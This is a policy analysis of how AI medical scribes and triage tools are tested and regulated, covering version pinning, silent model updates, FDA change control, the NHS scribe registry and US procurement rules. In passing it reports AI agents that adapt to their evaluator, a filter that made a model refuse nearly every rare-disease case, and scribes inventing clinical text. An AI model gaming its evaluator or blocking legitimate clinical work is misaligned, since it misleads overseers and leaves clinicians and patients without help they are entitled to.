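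A test of the stated task can reveal faults that come from the model. A programming test would have missed the toxic answers to general questions, but it would have had a good chance of finding the insecure code if it checked for security holes and not just whether the programs ran. Finding that code would have given the maker reason to reject the model without asking it any general questions.

Ordinary commercial products also differ from these experiments. Many makers only write prompts, without further training. Those that do train presumably try to use good examples, and the comparison with secure code gives no reason to expect broad misalignment from good examples. The risk is harder to judge for a scribe company that trains on thousands of old notes with uncorrected errors, because those errors would be accidental. The experiments show that narrow training can have side effects on unrelated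 tasks, but they don't measure how often this happens in products on sale. A maker can check its own product with little effort by asking the model the same few hundred unrelated questions before and after training.

### Three hundred clean notes

The number of test cases limits what a test can show. Suppose a company has experts check 300 of its scribe's notes against the recordings, and they find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, rates above about 1 percent, but not rates much lower than that. Over a million notes, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 serious errors.

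The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a scribe that made a serious error in one of every 1,000 notes would still complete the same test with no serious errors about 74 percent of the time. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 notes without a serious error, which would take about 2,500 hours to check.

A review of 300 notes should still catch common faults. At the rate the Davis physicians reported, about 16 of those notes would contain a potentially serious error. But the review can miss rare faults, and faults that are common only among a small group of patients. For example, 300 notes from an ordinary clinic may not include anyone with aphasia.

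Trying each case only once can also mislead testers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues presented 544 questions that people find easy, which they had developed from questions that at least one model had got wrong. They reported that the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 86 percent.

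Some drop is inevitable, because a model that sometimes fails is less likely to succeed several times in a row than once. But patients do describe the same problem in many ways. A triage product that handles "tight chest" correctly once may fail the next time, or when someone writes "pressure on my ribs". The average of 86 percent is not a forecast for scribes or triage products, because visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers and most of these products work with speech and text.

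Inconsistency also gives testers a simple way to find faults. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in Whisper's transcripts by running the same audio twice and comparing the results. A scribe company could test its notes the same way without knowing anything about the model, though someone would have to separate factual differences from differences in wording. The method misses any invented text that is the same in both runs.

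### Knowing where to look

People who would review only the finished product have a good counterargument. Product tests found invented diagnoses, wrong doses and missing symptoms in notes from AI scribes whose models the testers had never examined. Errors in the record harm patients, and product tests can measure those errors directly. On this view, information about the model mainly helps testers decide where to look.

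Knowing about a model's fault in advance can help testers a lot when the fault is rare overall but common in particular conditions. For example, a speech model might invent a sentence in one in ten consultations that include a long silence. If one consultation in 50 has such a silence, the fault affects one consultation in 500. A test of 300 ordinary consultations would then have a 55 percent chance of missing it. A tester who knew about the problem could use 30 recordings with long silences and have a 96 percent chance of seeing it.

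Published research on a model can also supply such hints. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases that Whisper most often invents. A scribe company can search its transcripts for these phrases automatically, without a clinician.

Testers can also get good hints from knowledge of clinics. In the British survey, 38 percent of the GPs using scribes said having several patients or carers in the room led to more errors, and 35 percent said the same of complex medical histories. A tester could build difficult cases from those answers without knowing which model the product used.

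Product tests are much worse at showing where a fault came from than at finding it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that the models in scribes are proprietary, so outsiders have to judge safety from the output. A regulator who has found an invented diagnosis in one product needs more than the output to know which others to check, though the output is enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy one scribe.

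### An experiment with two teams

Researchers could test whether information about the underlying models helps reviewers find faults. They could give two teams the same ten AI scribes, budget and number of hours, but give only one team the models' names and versions, the developers' lists of known failures, and details of any further training. A third group would then check a much larger set of recorded consultations to establish which serious faults the products really had.

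If both teams found nearly the same faults, regulators would have little reason to make developers file information about their models for product testing. If the informed team found many more faults, especially rare ones, regulators would have a strong argument for requiring it. The researchers would have to let the teams design their own test cases, since a fixed set would remove the informed team's advantage, which the study is meant to measure.

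A second experiment could trace faults to their source. The open-source scribe from Alberta lets an institution replace either the speech-recognition model or the language model. Researchers could run the same recordings through it, changing one model at a time and keeping the prompt the same. If a fault disappeared when a model was replaced, it would have come from that model, or at least from its combination with the prompt. To tell which, the researchers would have to vary the prompt as well.

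Neither experiment would show which faults harm patients, but England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body may provide some evidence. On 6 August 2026 it announced an investigation of scribes in hospitals, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). It will examine how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm, and expects to report in summer 2027. Its investigators will have a much better chance of tracing an error to the speech model, the language model or the doctor if hospitals have kept the recording, the transcript and the first draft of the note.

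## Whether an approval still holds after the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. If an AI medical scribe passes a review in March and runs on a different language model by June, the reviewers tested a product that doctors no longer use. Makers of ordinary software usually decide when their products change, but a company that rents a general-purpose model may not choose when the model changes and may not find out that it has.

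### Kinds of change

According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper mentions intentional modifications, passive evolution of a model, and updates by the outside company that developed it. For a product that runs on a hosted model, a finer division shows who decides and who knows:

| Change | Who decides | What the product maker sees |
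|---|---|---|
| New version under a new name | The developer releases it, and the maker chooses whether to switch | An announcement, and usually time for testing |
| Silent update behind the same name | The developer or the company hosting the model | Possibly nothing |
| Withdrawn version | The developer | A deadline for moving to another version |
| Changed safety filter | Usually the developer | New refusals, or answers that the filter used to block |
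| New prompt or new supplier | The maker | The whole change |

A new filter can affect a product more than a new model does. A tool that suggests rare diagnoses could suddenly stop working if a developer added a block like the one that apparently made Fable 5 refuse nearly every rare-disease case.

The product maker's own changes can look harmless because they are small, but adding "keep the note short" to an AI medical scribe's prompt might make it leave out a drug allergy.

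### Pinning a version

Version pinning can protect a maker from some of these changes. The maker sets its software to use one dated version of the model instead of whichever version the developer currently offers under a general name. The maker can then test a new version while patients still use the old one. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their model vendors now.

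Pinning works only while the developer keeps the old version running. Suppose a maker starts testing a version on the day of its release, spends nine months gathering evidence and waits three months for clearance. If the developer retires the version 18 months after release, the maker has six months to sell the product in the form that the FDA cleared. A contract could keep the version available for longer, but a small device company may not have much bargaining power.

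The maker could instead choose an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, and run its own copy for as long as it likes. Renting such a model from a hosting company is not enough, because the host may change it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. In each check, the researchers requested a single token, which is a word or part of a word, and recorded the probability the model assigned to it. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, and 34 of those suspected changes involved open-weight models. That share may partly reflect the mix of models they tracked, and a shift in probabilities need not change any answer. When they asked two of the hosting companies about suspected changes, both declined to share details, and one added that it makes changes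 regularly.

Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 evaluated AI agents that adapt to their evaluator. In May 2026, the evaluator had a clear effect in all eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it had no effect in any of eight runs. The researchers concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. Something probably did change, but a fault elsewhere in the software could also produce a result of exactly zero every time, and this is a single case.

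### How much the answers change

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* defines repeatability as agreement between outputs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions specified in advance. A maker has to know how repeatable its product's outputs are to tell whether an update changed anything.

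Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested whether 14 commercial deployments gave the same answer when a request was repeated. A deployment here is a model reached by a particular route, such as the developer's own API or a cloud company's. Each of 70 requests asked the model to judge from public FDA documents whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent every request five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their answer to at least one request. Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three answers to one request within a day.

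For 13 deployments, labels differed no more between the two days than within a single day. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each day, it gave each request the same label all five times, but one or two requests got a different label on the second day, even though the model's name hadn't changed. A maker that tested it for only one day would have called its labels stable. The study doesn't show which labels were right or why they changed.

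The full output of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, varied on 31 of the 70 requests sent through Anthropic's API but on only two sent through Amazon's service. A maker that changes supplier but keeps the same model should therefore test its product again.

Suzuki also got 700 identical outputs over two days from an open-weight model on his own server, using software that keeps other requests on the server from affecting each answer. When eight senders used the server at once, turning that feature off made the output vary on 58 of 70 requests. Some variation therefore comes from how a company runs a model, and a product maker that runs its own model can remove that variation, though doing so makes the model somewhat slower.

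New versions bring larger changes, which can be improvements or setbacks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how models graded essays before and after five version changes. Grading severity shifted in all five. On a standard measure of agreement between raters, Claude Sonnet improved slightly from version 4 to 4.5, then declined by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. None of the five updates passed the paper's test for whether agreement stayed equivalent. A maker that had switched to Sonnet 4.5 with good results would still have needed to test 4.6 before relying on it.

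An update can also improve a model's average performance while making its results worse in particular cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted these losses in models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused losses in 2.3 percent of cases. Another prompt produced much higher rates for nearly all model families, so a rate measured on one product may not apply to another.

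The medical evidence is thinner than the evidence on essays and search results, and mostly older. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules and papillary thyroid cancer*, researchers gave three chatbots 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to clinical guidelines and others moved them further away. Some of this may be ordinary variation between repeated queries. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, cites one study in which only 32 percent of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the same query, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

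Behaviour in long conversations can change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the tests. For a product that talks to patients, this could matter more than a change of a few points in a medical exam score.

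Small tests are easy to misread. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the infrastructure, but given Suzuki's results, ordinary variation between runs seems at least as likely. The paper also reports that a model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, which would break many products even if the code was good.

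A maker would save a lot of work if it could predict which cases a model update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that did this reliably. On the same programming test, one measure predicted these failures much better for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 than for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

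Under American rules, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must submit a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The effect can be good or bad. In the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the agency takes makers through a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the maker probably doesn't need a new submission.
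2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? Again, probably not.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? Then the maker probably does.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? Probably yes here too.

If none of these questions leads to a submission, the maker documents its reasoning and goes ahead.

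Suppose the maker of a cleared triage aid wants to replace its language model with a newer one. The new model might miss heart attacks that the old one caught, which is a risk of serious harm. The answer to the third question depends partly on the product's design. If fixed code already sends every caller with chest pain to a nurse, the product may control that risk whichever model it uses.

The FDA requires a new submission if the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, even when routine testing finds nothing unexpected. The maker must also compare the changed product with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version, so several small updates can together require a new submission.

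This guidance is from 2017, but the FDA still cited it in UpDoc's clearance letter. One of its examples is an operating system upgrade that has unintended effects on a device. Device makers can usually put off such an upgrade until they have tested it, but they can't put off a silent update to a hosted model.

#### Change control plans

A change control plan lets a maker get permission for changes in advance. The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025). The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, states what results count as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, the listed changes need no new submission.

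Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) summarises some of the FDA's examples. A plan could cover retraining a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but not adding a claim that the monitor predicts something new. It could also cover extending a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not turning it into a tool for patients.

A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. Ballard Spahr says the plan should also include criteria for rolling back a bad update. A maker can roll back its own software, but it can't return to a hosted model that the developer has withdrawn. The study of search results found that reverting after a successful upgrade could spoil substantially more cases than the upgrade had.

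#### UpDoc's plan

UpDoc, whose insulin software the FDA cleared in December 2025, has such a plan. The FDA's decision summary refers to "six categories of modifications" but lists five, and the company's summary also gives five. They cover:

- default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting glucose or the symptoms that the system recognises as signs of low blood sugar
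- the insulin products it supports, including newly approved ones
- dosing features, such as support for sliding scales
- the user interface, including versions in Spanish or Mandarin
- ways of entering data, such as a new glucose monitor or voice commands

Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic. The updated software must also pass all its automated tests, and data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand.

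None of the listed categories mentions replacing a language model, but an outsider can't tell from this whether UpDoc could replace one without a new submission. The public documents only summarise the plan, and a change outside the plan needs a new submission only if it meets the ordinary legal test. The company wrote that it would evaluate any such change to decide whether it needed a new submission.

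The 100 percent pass rate suits a dose calculator better than a conversation. A language model that recorded one in 1,000 glucose readings wrongly would still have a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row.

### Changes that the maker didn't start

The FDA has not decided what a device maker must do when the developer of the underlying model changes it. Arnold & Porter reports that the options for changes in general range from recording the change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation beforehand. The FDA asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models, and Covington notes that the agency mentioned contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. According to Hall Render, the maker could repeat the tests from its original application after a change and compare the results.

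Advance authorisation works only if someone can hold the change back. If the model's developer has already updated it, the product's maker can either withdraw the product or keep selling a version that the FDA hasn't authorised. Lenz points out a related problem with the quality rules. A design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger it.

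In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA a technical control that repeats a fixed test every night. This could catch a large unannounced change to the model within a day. The maker would need to know how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. Otherwise, it would keep mistaking normal variation for updates and investigating it.

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count. This exception resembles an American change control plan.

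The European test leaves some of the same uncertainty. An unplanned update that makes a triage aid miss more emergencies could well affect its compliance on accuracy, but the maker might need months of data to find out. Article 25 also makes a third party responsible as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. It is unclear whether that would apply to a developer that updates one model for thousands of customers and doesn't know the triage aid exists. The high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators have had little need to decide.

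### Eight hundred notes

Monitoring can detect a bad update after release, but it needs many cases. Suppose an update raises the share of a scribe's notes with a serious error from 1 percent to 2 percent. A clinic wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the increase and will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power).

The number of notes it has to check is approximately:

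n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 793

The square roots measure how much chance affects the result at each error rate. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent and 80 percent that the clinic chose. Because the formula divides by the difference between the rates, detecting a smaller change requires a larger sample.

In about 800 notes, the clinic should expect eight serious errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so it could raise the alarm once it finds 13. Checking 800 notes at five minutes each takes about 67 hours. If the clinic has two doctors who each see 25 patients a day, and they check ten notes a day between them, they will finish after 80 working days, or about four months. By then the scribe will have put about 40 more serious errors into draft notes than it would have at the old rate, and the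 developer may have updated the model again.

The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 1,800 notes from each version. Larger changes take far fewer notes to detect. A jump from 1 to 5 percent would take roughly 80.

A small clinic therefore can't be the main safeguard against a modest decline. But if 100 clinics with the same scribe each spent 40 minutes checking eight notes, together they could detect it. Someone would have to collect the results and make sure the clinics used the same version and the same definition of a serious error. The product maker is the obvious candidate, but a group of buyers could also do it.

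A maker that still has access to both versions of the model can run stored cases through each and compare the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes, such as from answering to refusing. If the outcome changes in 200 of 10,000 stored triage cases, nurses can review those 200 first. This method would miss a changed sentence in a scribe's note because the outcome is still a note, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

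### Repairing faults and keeping them

Freezing a model avoids the dangers of updates but also preserves the model's faults. For example, OpenAI's 2023 update to Whisper removed most of the invented text that researchers had found. If a scribe company had pinned the earlier version to protect its approval, its product would have kept inventing sentences.

American rules can slow such repairs. The FDA says a change meant to significantly reduce a known risk probably needs a new 510(k). Suppose a maker finds that a new model misreads half as many glucose values as its current one. If the review takes 85 days, as UpDoc's did, patients will keep using the worse model for nearly three months.

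The case for waiting is that the maker may be wrong that the new model is better. It might have tested glucose readings thoroughly but never noticed that the new model overlooks symptoms mentioned in passing. A change control plan is a reasonable compromise if the maker can specify tests that would catch this and can keep the old version running until the new one passes. Both conditions are harder to meet when the maker rents the model from another company.

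We lack evidence on how often updates make products worse in practice, and whether makers' tests catch it. Researchers could follow ten medical products for a year. At each update, they would run the same 5,000 stored cases through the old and new versions, twice each to measure ordinary variation. Clinicians would mark the serious errors without knowing which version they were judging. The maker would run its usual tests separately. Researchers would also send the same small set of requests every day to help date any unannounced changes.

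If nearly all the updates reduced serious errors, and the makers' tests caught the exceptions, regulators could let makers install new models under a plan without another review. If the tests often missed updates that harmed the product, there would be a strong case for requiring developers to give notice and keep old versions available while someone outside the company checked the new one.

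## Whether buyers check the model

A buyer can demand notice of model changes even if no regulator requires it. It can also ask which model a product runs on, try the product in its own clinics, and stop paying if the results are bad. The MHRA doesn't regard an AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises as a medical device, so the buyer's check may be the only outside check before British doctors use it.

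The English health service requires hospitals buying an AI scribe to collect many documents about the product but few about its model. The US government requires agencies buying AI to ask about the model itself, but mainly to find out whether it is truthful and politically neutral.

### The English registry

In October 2025, NHS England, the English health service, announced a registry where scribe suppliers would show that they meet its standards. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* reported that some criteria would be specific to AI and language models. The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. Each hospital or GP practice still chooses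 and buys its own scribe.

Buyers follow NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version. NHS England's February 2026 notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, lists what suppliers submit. The table combines both documents and includes the July 2026 change on device registration.

| Requirement | What it examines | Who vouches for it |
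|---|---|---|
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form | Paperwork | Supplier |
| Clinical safety case | Paperwork on the product's risks | Supplier |
| Data security | Paperwork | Supplier and buyer, with a certificate for part of it |
| Device registration, if the scribe is a device | Paperwork | Supplier for Class I; an approved body too for higher classes |
| Written answers on model accuracy, control, boundaries and bias | Paperwork on the product and perhaps the model | Supplier |
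| Safeguards that keep output within the stated use | The product's design | Supplier |
| Demonstration videos, up to three minutes each | The product's performance on chosen examples | Supplier; registry staff watch them |
| Evidence of benefit in the NHS | The product's performance | Supplier, through case studies or reports |
| Links to patient record systems | Paperwork on compatibility | Supplier |
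| Prices, product descriptions and a signed declaration | Paperwork | Supplier |
| Local safety case and data protection assessment | Paperwork on the product in one organisation | Buyer |
| Uptime and response times | The product's performance, but not the content of its notes | Supplier reports; buyer sets targets |
| Audits of notes, including for patients with different accents | The product's performance | Buyer |
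| Approval of each note | The product's performance | The clinician |
| Review of new functions | Whether the product has become a device | Buyer |

Before the purchase, nearly all assurances come from the suppliers themselves. Registry staff review an application within two weeks, and NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes their work as "preliminary completion checks". They give feedback on suppliers' demonstration videos, but a supplier can re-record a demonstration until the product writes a correct note. The notice sets no maximum error rate.

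The evidence of benefit doesn't have to include an error rate either. The best-known English study, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, covered more than 17,000 patient encounters with the Tortus scribe at nine London sites. According to Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech*, clinicians spent 23.5 percent more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2 percent shorter. These figures are useful to a hospital, but a scribe that invented a line in one of every 20 notes could produce the same results.

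The written answers on "model accuracy and control" come closest to a check of the underlying model. A supplier might give the model's name, version and measured error rates, or only general reassurance. The guidance also lists many questions for buyers to put to suppliers and their own experts, such as whether the product can handle aphasia and whether it recommends treatments. The list doesn't include questions about which language model the scribe uses, who developed it, or whether it can change without notice. NHS England warns that externally hosted models bring risks because the buyer lacks control over them, but it discusses this mainly as a data security problem.

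The clearest instruction about the model is in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), a letter that NHS England and the MHRA sent to health service leaders on 29 July 2026. It says boards should make sure their contracts let them monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A hospital with such a contract could test a new model before its doctors had to use it, but it would have to negotiate those rights itself.

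NHS England expects more of buyers once a scribe is in use. They should audit notes, compare the supplier's reported figures with what they observe, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This would be a real test of the product, though the guidance doesn't specify how many notes to check. In its planning framework, NHS England directs hospitals to deploy scribes "at pace", while it plans to publish more help with evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

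### Whether a simple scribe needs device registration

The registry's rules on device registration have been confusing. According to York (2026), in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*, NHS England published guidance in April 2025 that treated almost any processing beyond simple transcription as a reason to regulate a scribe as a device. York, who works for a consultancy that helps companies register devices, describes suppliers rushing to write technical files and register with the MHRA. In February 2026 the registry still required every supplier to show registration in Class I, the lowest device class.

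On 29 July the MHRA published its view that simple scribes are not medical devices. NHS England's guidance now tells buyers to check registration "as applicable". The registry notice changed the same morning. The new version, also titled *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, no longer lists Class I registration among the things suppliers must demonstrate, but its opening description still says they "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation".

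Lawyers and consultants interpret this differently. The law firm Bird & Bird writes that registration is necessary "where applicable", but also that suppliers will "generally" need it to join the registry. York writes that the registry no longer requires it from every supplier.

York is almost certainly right. NHS England changed the guidance and the list of requirements in the same direction on the same day, and the conflicting sentence appears word for word in the February notice, so it looks like a leftover. It would also make little sense as a rule, because a scribe that only summarises doesn't need Class I registration and one that suggests diagnoses may need a higher class. Under the current text, a simple scribe can join the registry without being a medical device, while a scribe with medical functions must have the registration that device law requires.

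The change removed less outside scrutiny than it might seem, because makers of Class I devices certify themselves. But along with registration, it dropped the February list's requirement for documents showing how the supplier would monitor safety after release. Device makers must also report serious incidents to the MHRA. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

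techUK, the technology industry's trade body, disagrees. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) calls the old requirement a cautious interim position and notes that hospitals may still make device status a condition of purchase. A hospital that mainly wants incident reports and safety monitoring could write those into the contract instead, without asking the maker of a simple scribe to register it as a device when it isn't one.

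### What suppliers claimed in November 2025

A hospital that looks beyond the registry has many products to sort through. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 products marketed as AI scribes in a search of the web, NHS procurement sites and the MHRA's register between 1 and 15 November 2025, before the registry opened.

Only nine of the products explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. The researchers could confirm that six of them were on the MHRA's register, under the same company or a clearly linked one. Eighty-eight products had a data protection statement, but supporting evidence, such as a data protection impact assessment, was rarely available. Buyers had to contact the company or arrange a demonstration to get access to 51 of the products.

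The abstract's four categories of access add up to 121 products, not 118, and its percentages also fit a total of 121. This small inconsistency doesn't affect the main finding.

The low number of registered products is less alarming now than it was in November 2025. Many of the other 109 products may only transcribe and summarise, in which case the MHRA would not expect them to be registered. The three claims that the researchers couldn't confirm are more troubling, though a company might have registered under a name they didn't recognise. The study relied on public information, and suppliers may show more to serious buyers.

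The researchers recorded features, data protection statements, device registration, claimed NHS use and access, but not which language model each product used. So a buyer who could verify every claim in the study would still not learn which model a product used.

### What US agencies must ask

American federal agencies have to ask about the language models they buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a December 2025 memo from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget that carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". Under the memo, agencies' contracts must require models to be truthful, including about uncertainty, and ideologically neutral.

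To judge this, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which the model developer usually writes
- a model, system or data card, which may summarise the training, known risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

If its planned use calls for it, the agency can ask for more information, such as the instructions built into the system, the content filters, the results of bias tests, and details of any training done outside the United States. A vendor that didn't develop the model may also have to disclose how it modified the model, for example through further training or its own filters.

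A federal veterans' hospital buying a scribe would have to request documents on the language model as well as the product, which goes beyond the English guidance. If the model card said that the model sometimes invents facts in long summaries, the hospital could test for this. But the card would probably report general benchmarks, not performance on consultations. The product maker might have little else to offer, since Vought accepts that what a reseller or software integrator can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

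Agencies carry out the memo through their contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) instructs purchasing staff to include a clause requiring contractors to document known failures and give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The department can withhold payment if a contractor doesn't correct a breach. It also requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before anyone uses the system.

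The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, proposed a clause in June 2026 that goes further. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes its terms. The main contractor would have to pass duties down to the model's developer or collect an attestation that the developer had met them. The contractor would have to give the government 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that made outputs materially less truthful or less safe. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor would have to give the government trial access to its successor.

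These terms would solve some of the problems with hosted models if developers accepted them. But the seven-day rule applies only once the contractor identifies a decline, so a contractor that never tests its product will have nothing to report. The government could find the decline itself, because the clause would let it run automated tests of truthfulness, safety and bias without revealing the questions, but the clause wouldn't require it to run them.

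GSA has since issued a revised clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that agencies could use it immediately, before formal rulemaking, but *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date it took effect. GSA made some changes that industry had requested, so some details of the June version may no longer apply.

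#### Models inside other software

Many agencies will get a language model as a feature of other software, such as a record system that can also draft notes. Vought's memo requires agencies to request information about the model's development and operation in these cases too. The memo doesn't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, and agencies needn't apply its requirements to models they get under a free open-source licence.

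The rules that put the memo into practice are narrower. The Department of Energy applies its instructions when AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, and may exempt common commercial products with minor AI features, such as Microsoft Office. GSA's June clause would not have applied to models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, or to models whose function was incidental to the main purpose of the purchase.

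Some exemption is sensible, because few people would want a month's notice of every change to a tool that rewrites emails. But whether a feature counts as minor depends on what else is in the package, not on the harm it could do. The language model is clearly the main function of a scribe that a hospital buys separately. If the same scribe comes with a record system that also handles appointments, prescriptions and billing, the supplier could argue that the model is incidental, even though the scribe would invent the same diagnoses. Hospitals in England can get scribes either way, from their record system's supplier or as an add-on from another company.

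### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In one prominent case, the Pentagon considered the company that developed the model, not just the product, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

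*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The underlying concern is reasonable, since an army can't easily depend on software that its supplier might restrict during an operation.

But a buyer that dislikes a supplier's conditions can usually buy from someone else without declaring the supplier a risk. Other developers can influence their models too, so this ability alone doesn't explain why the government should single out Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. That designation rested on a different law, so the finding can coexist with the appeals ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

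The case is about who controls a supplier's model, not how safely a product works. The Pentagon would have the same concern if Claude never made a mistake, and a hospital could run a model on its own computers, with no way for the developer to interfere, and still get notes with invented diagnoses. The case shows that a powerful buyer can take action over a model developer, but it provides no evidence that buyers test models for safety.

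Both questions can also arise in a single contract. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released a draft of its clause after the government's break with Anthropic. The June version would stop a model from refusing government work because of the contractor's own discretionary policies. It would not require retraining a model or altering its weights, but a product maker might have to remove a filter that it considers a safety measure. The agency would then have to decide whether the filter prevented harm or merely enforced the company's preferences.

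### What buyers can and can't do

Buyers have some advantages over regulators. A hospital can test a scribe with its own patients, accents and microphones. NHS England allows trials of up to four months, as long as nobody uses them to avoid the other requirements. In four months, one busy doctor would produce about 2,000 notes, and a clinician could check 300 of them in about 25 hours if the hospital had kept the recordings. Contracts are also easier to change than laws, so a hospital could demand a fixed model version in its next contract without waiting for the legal definition of a medical device to change.

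English hospitals also have a strong reason to check. NHS England warns that hospitals may be liable for harm from AI products because they owe patients a duty of care that they can't hand to a supplier. A contract can make the supplier share the cost, but this is of limited use if the supplier is a small company without enough insurance.

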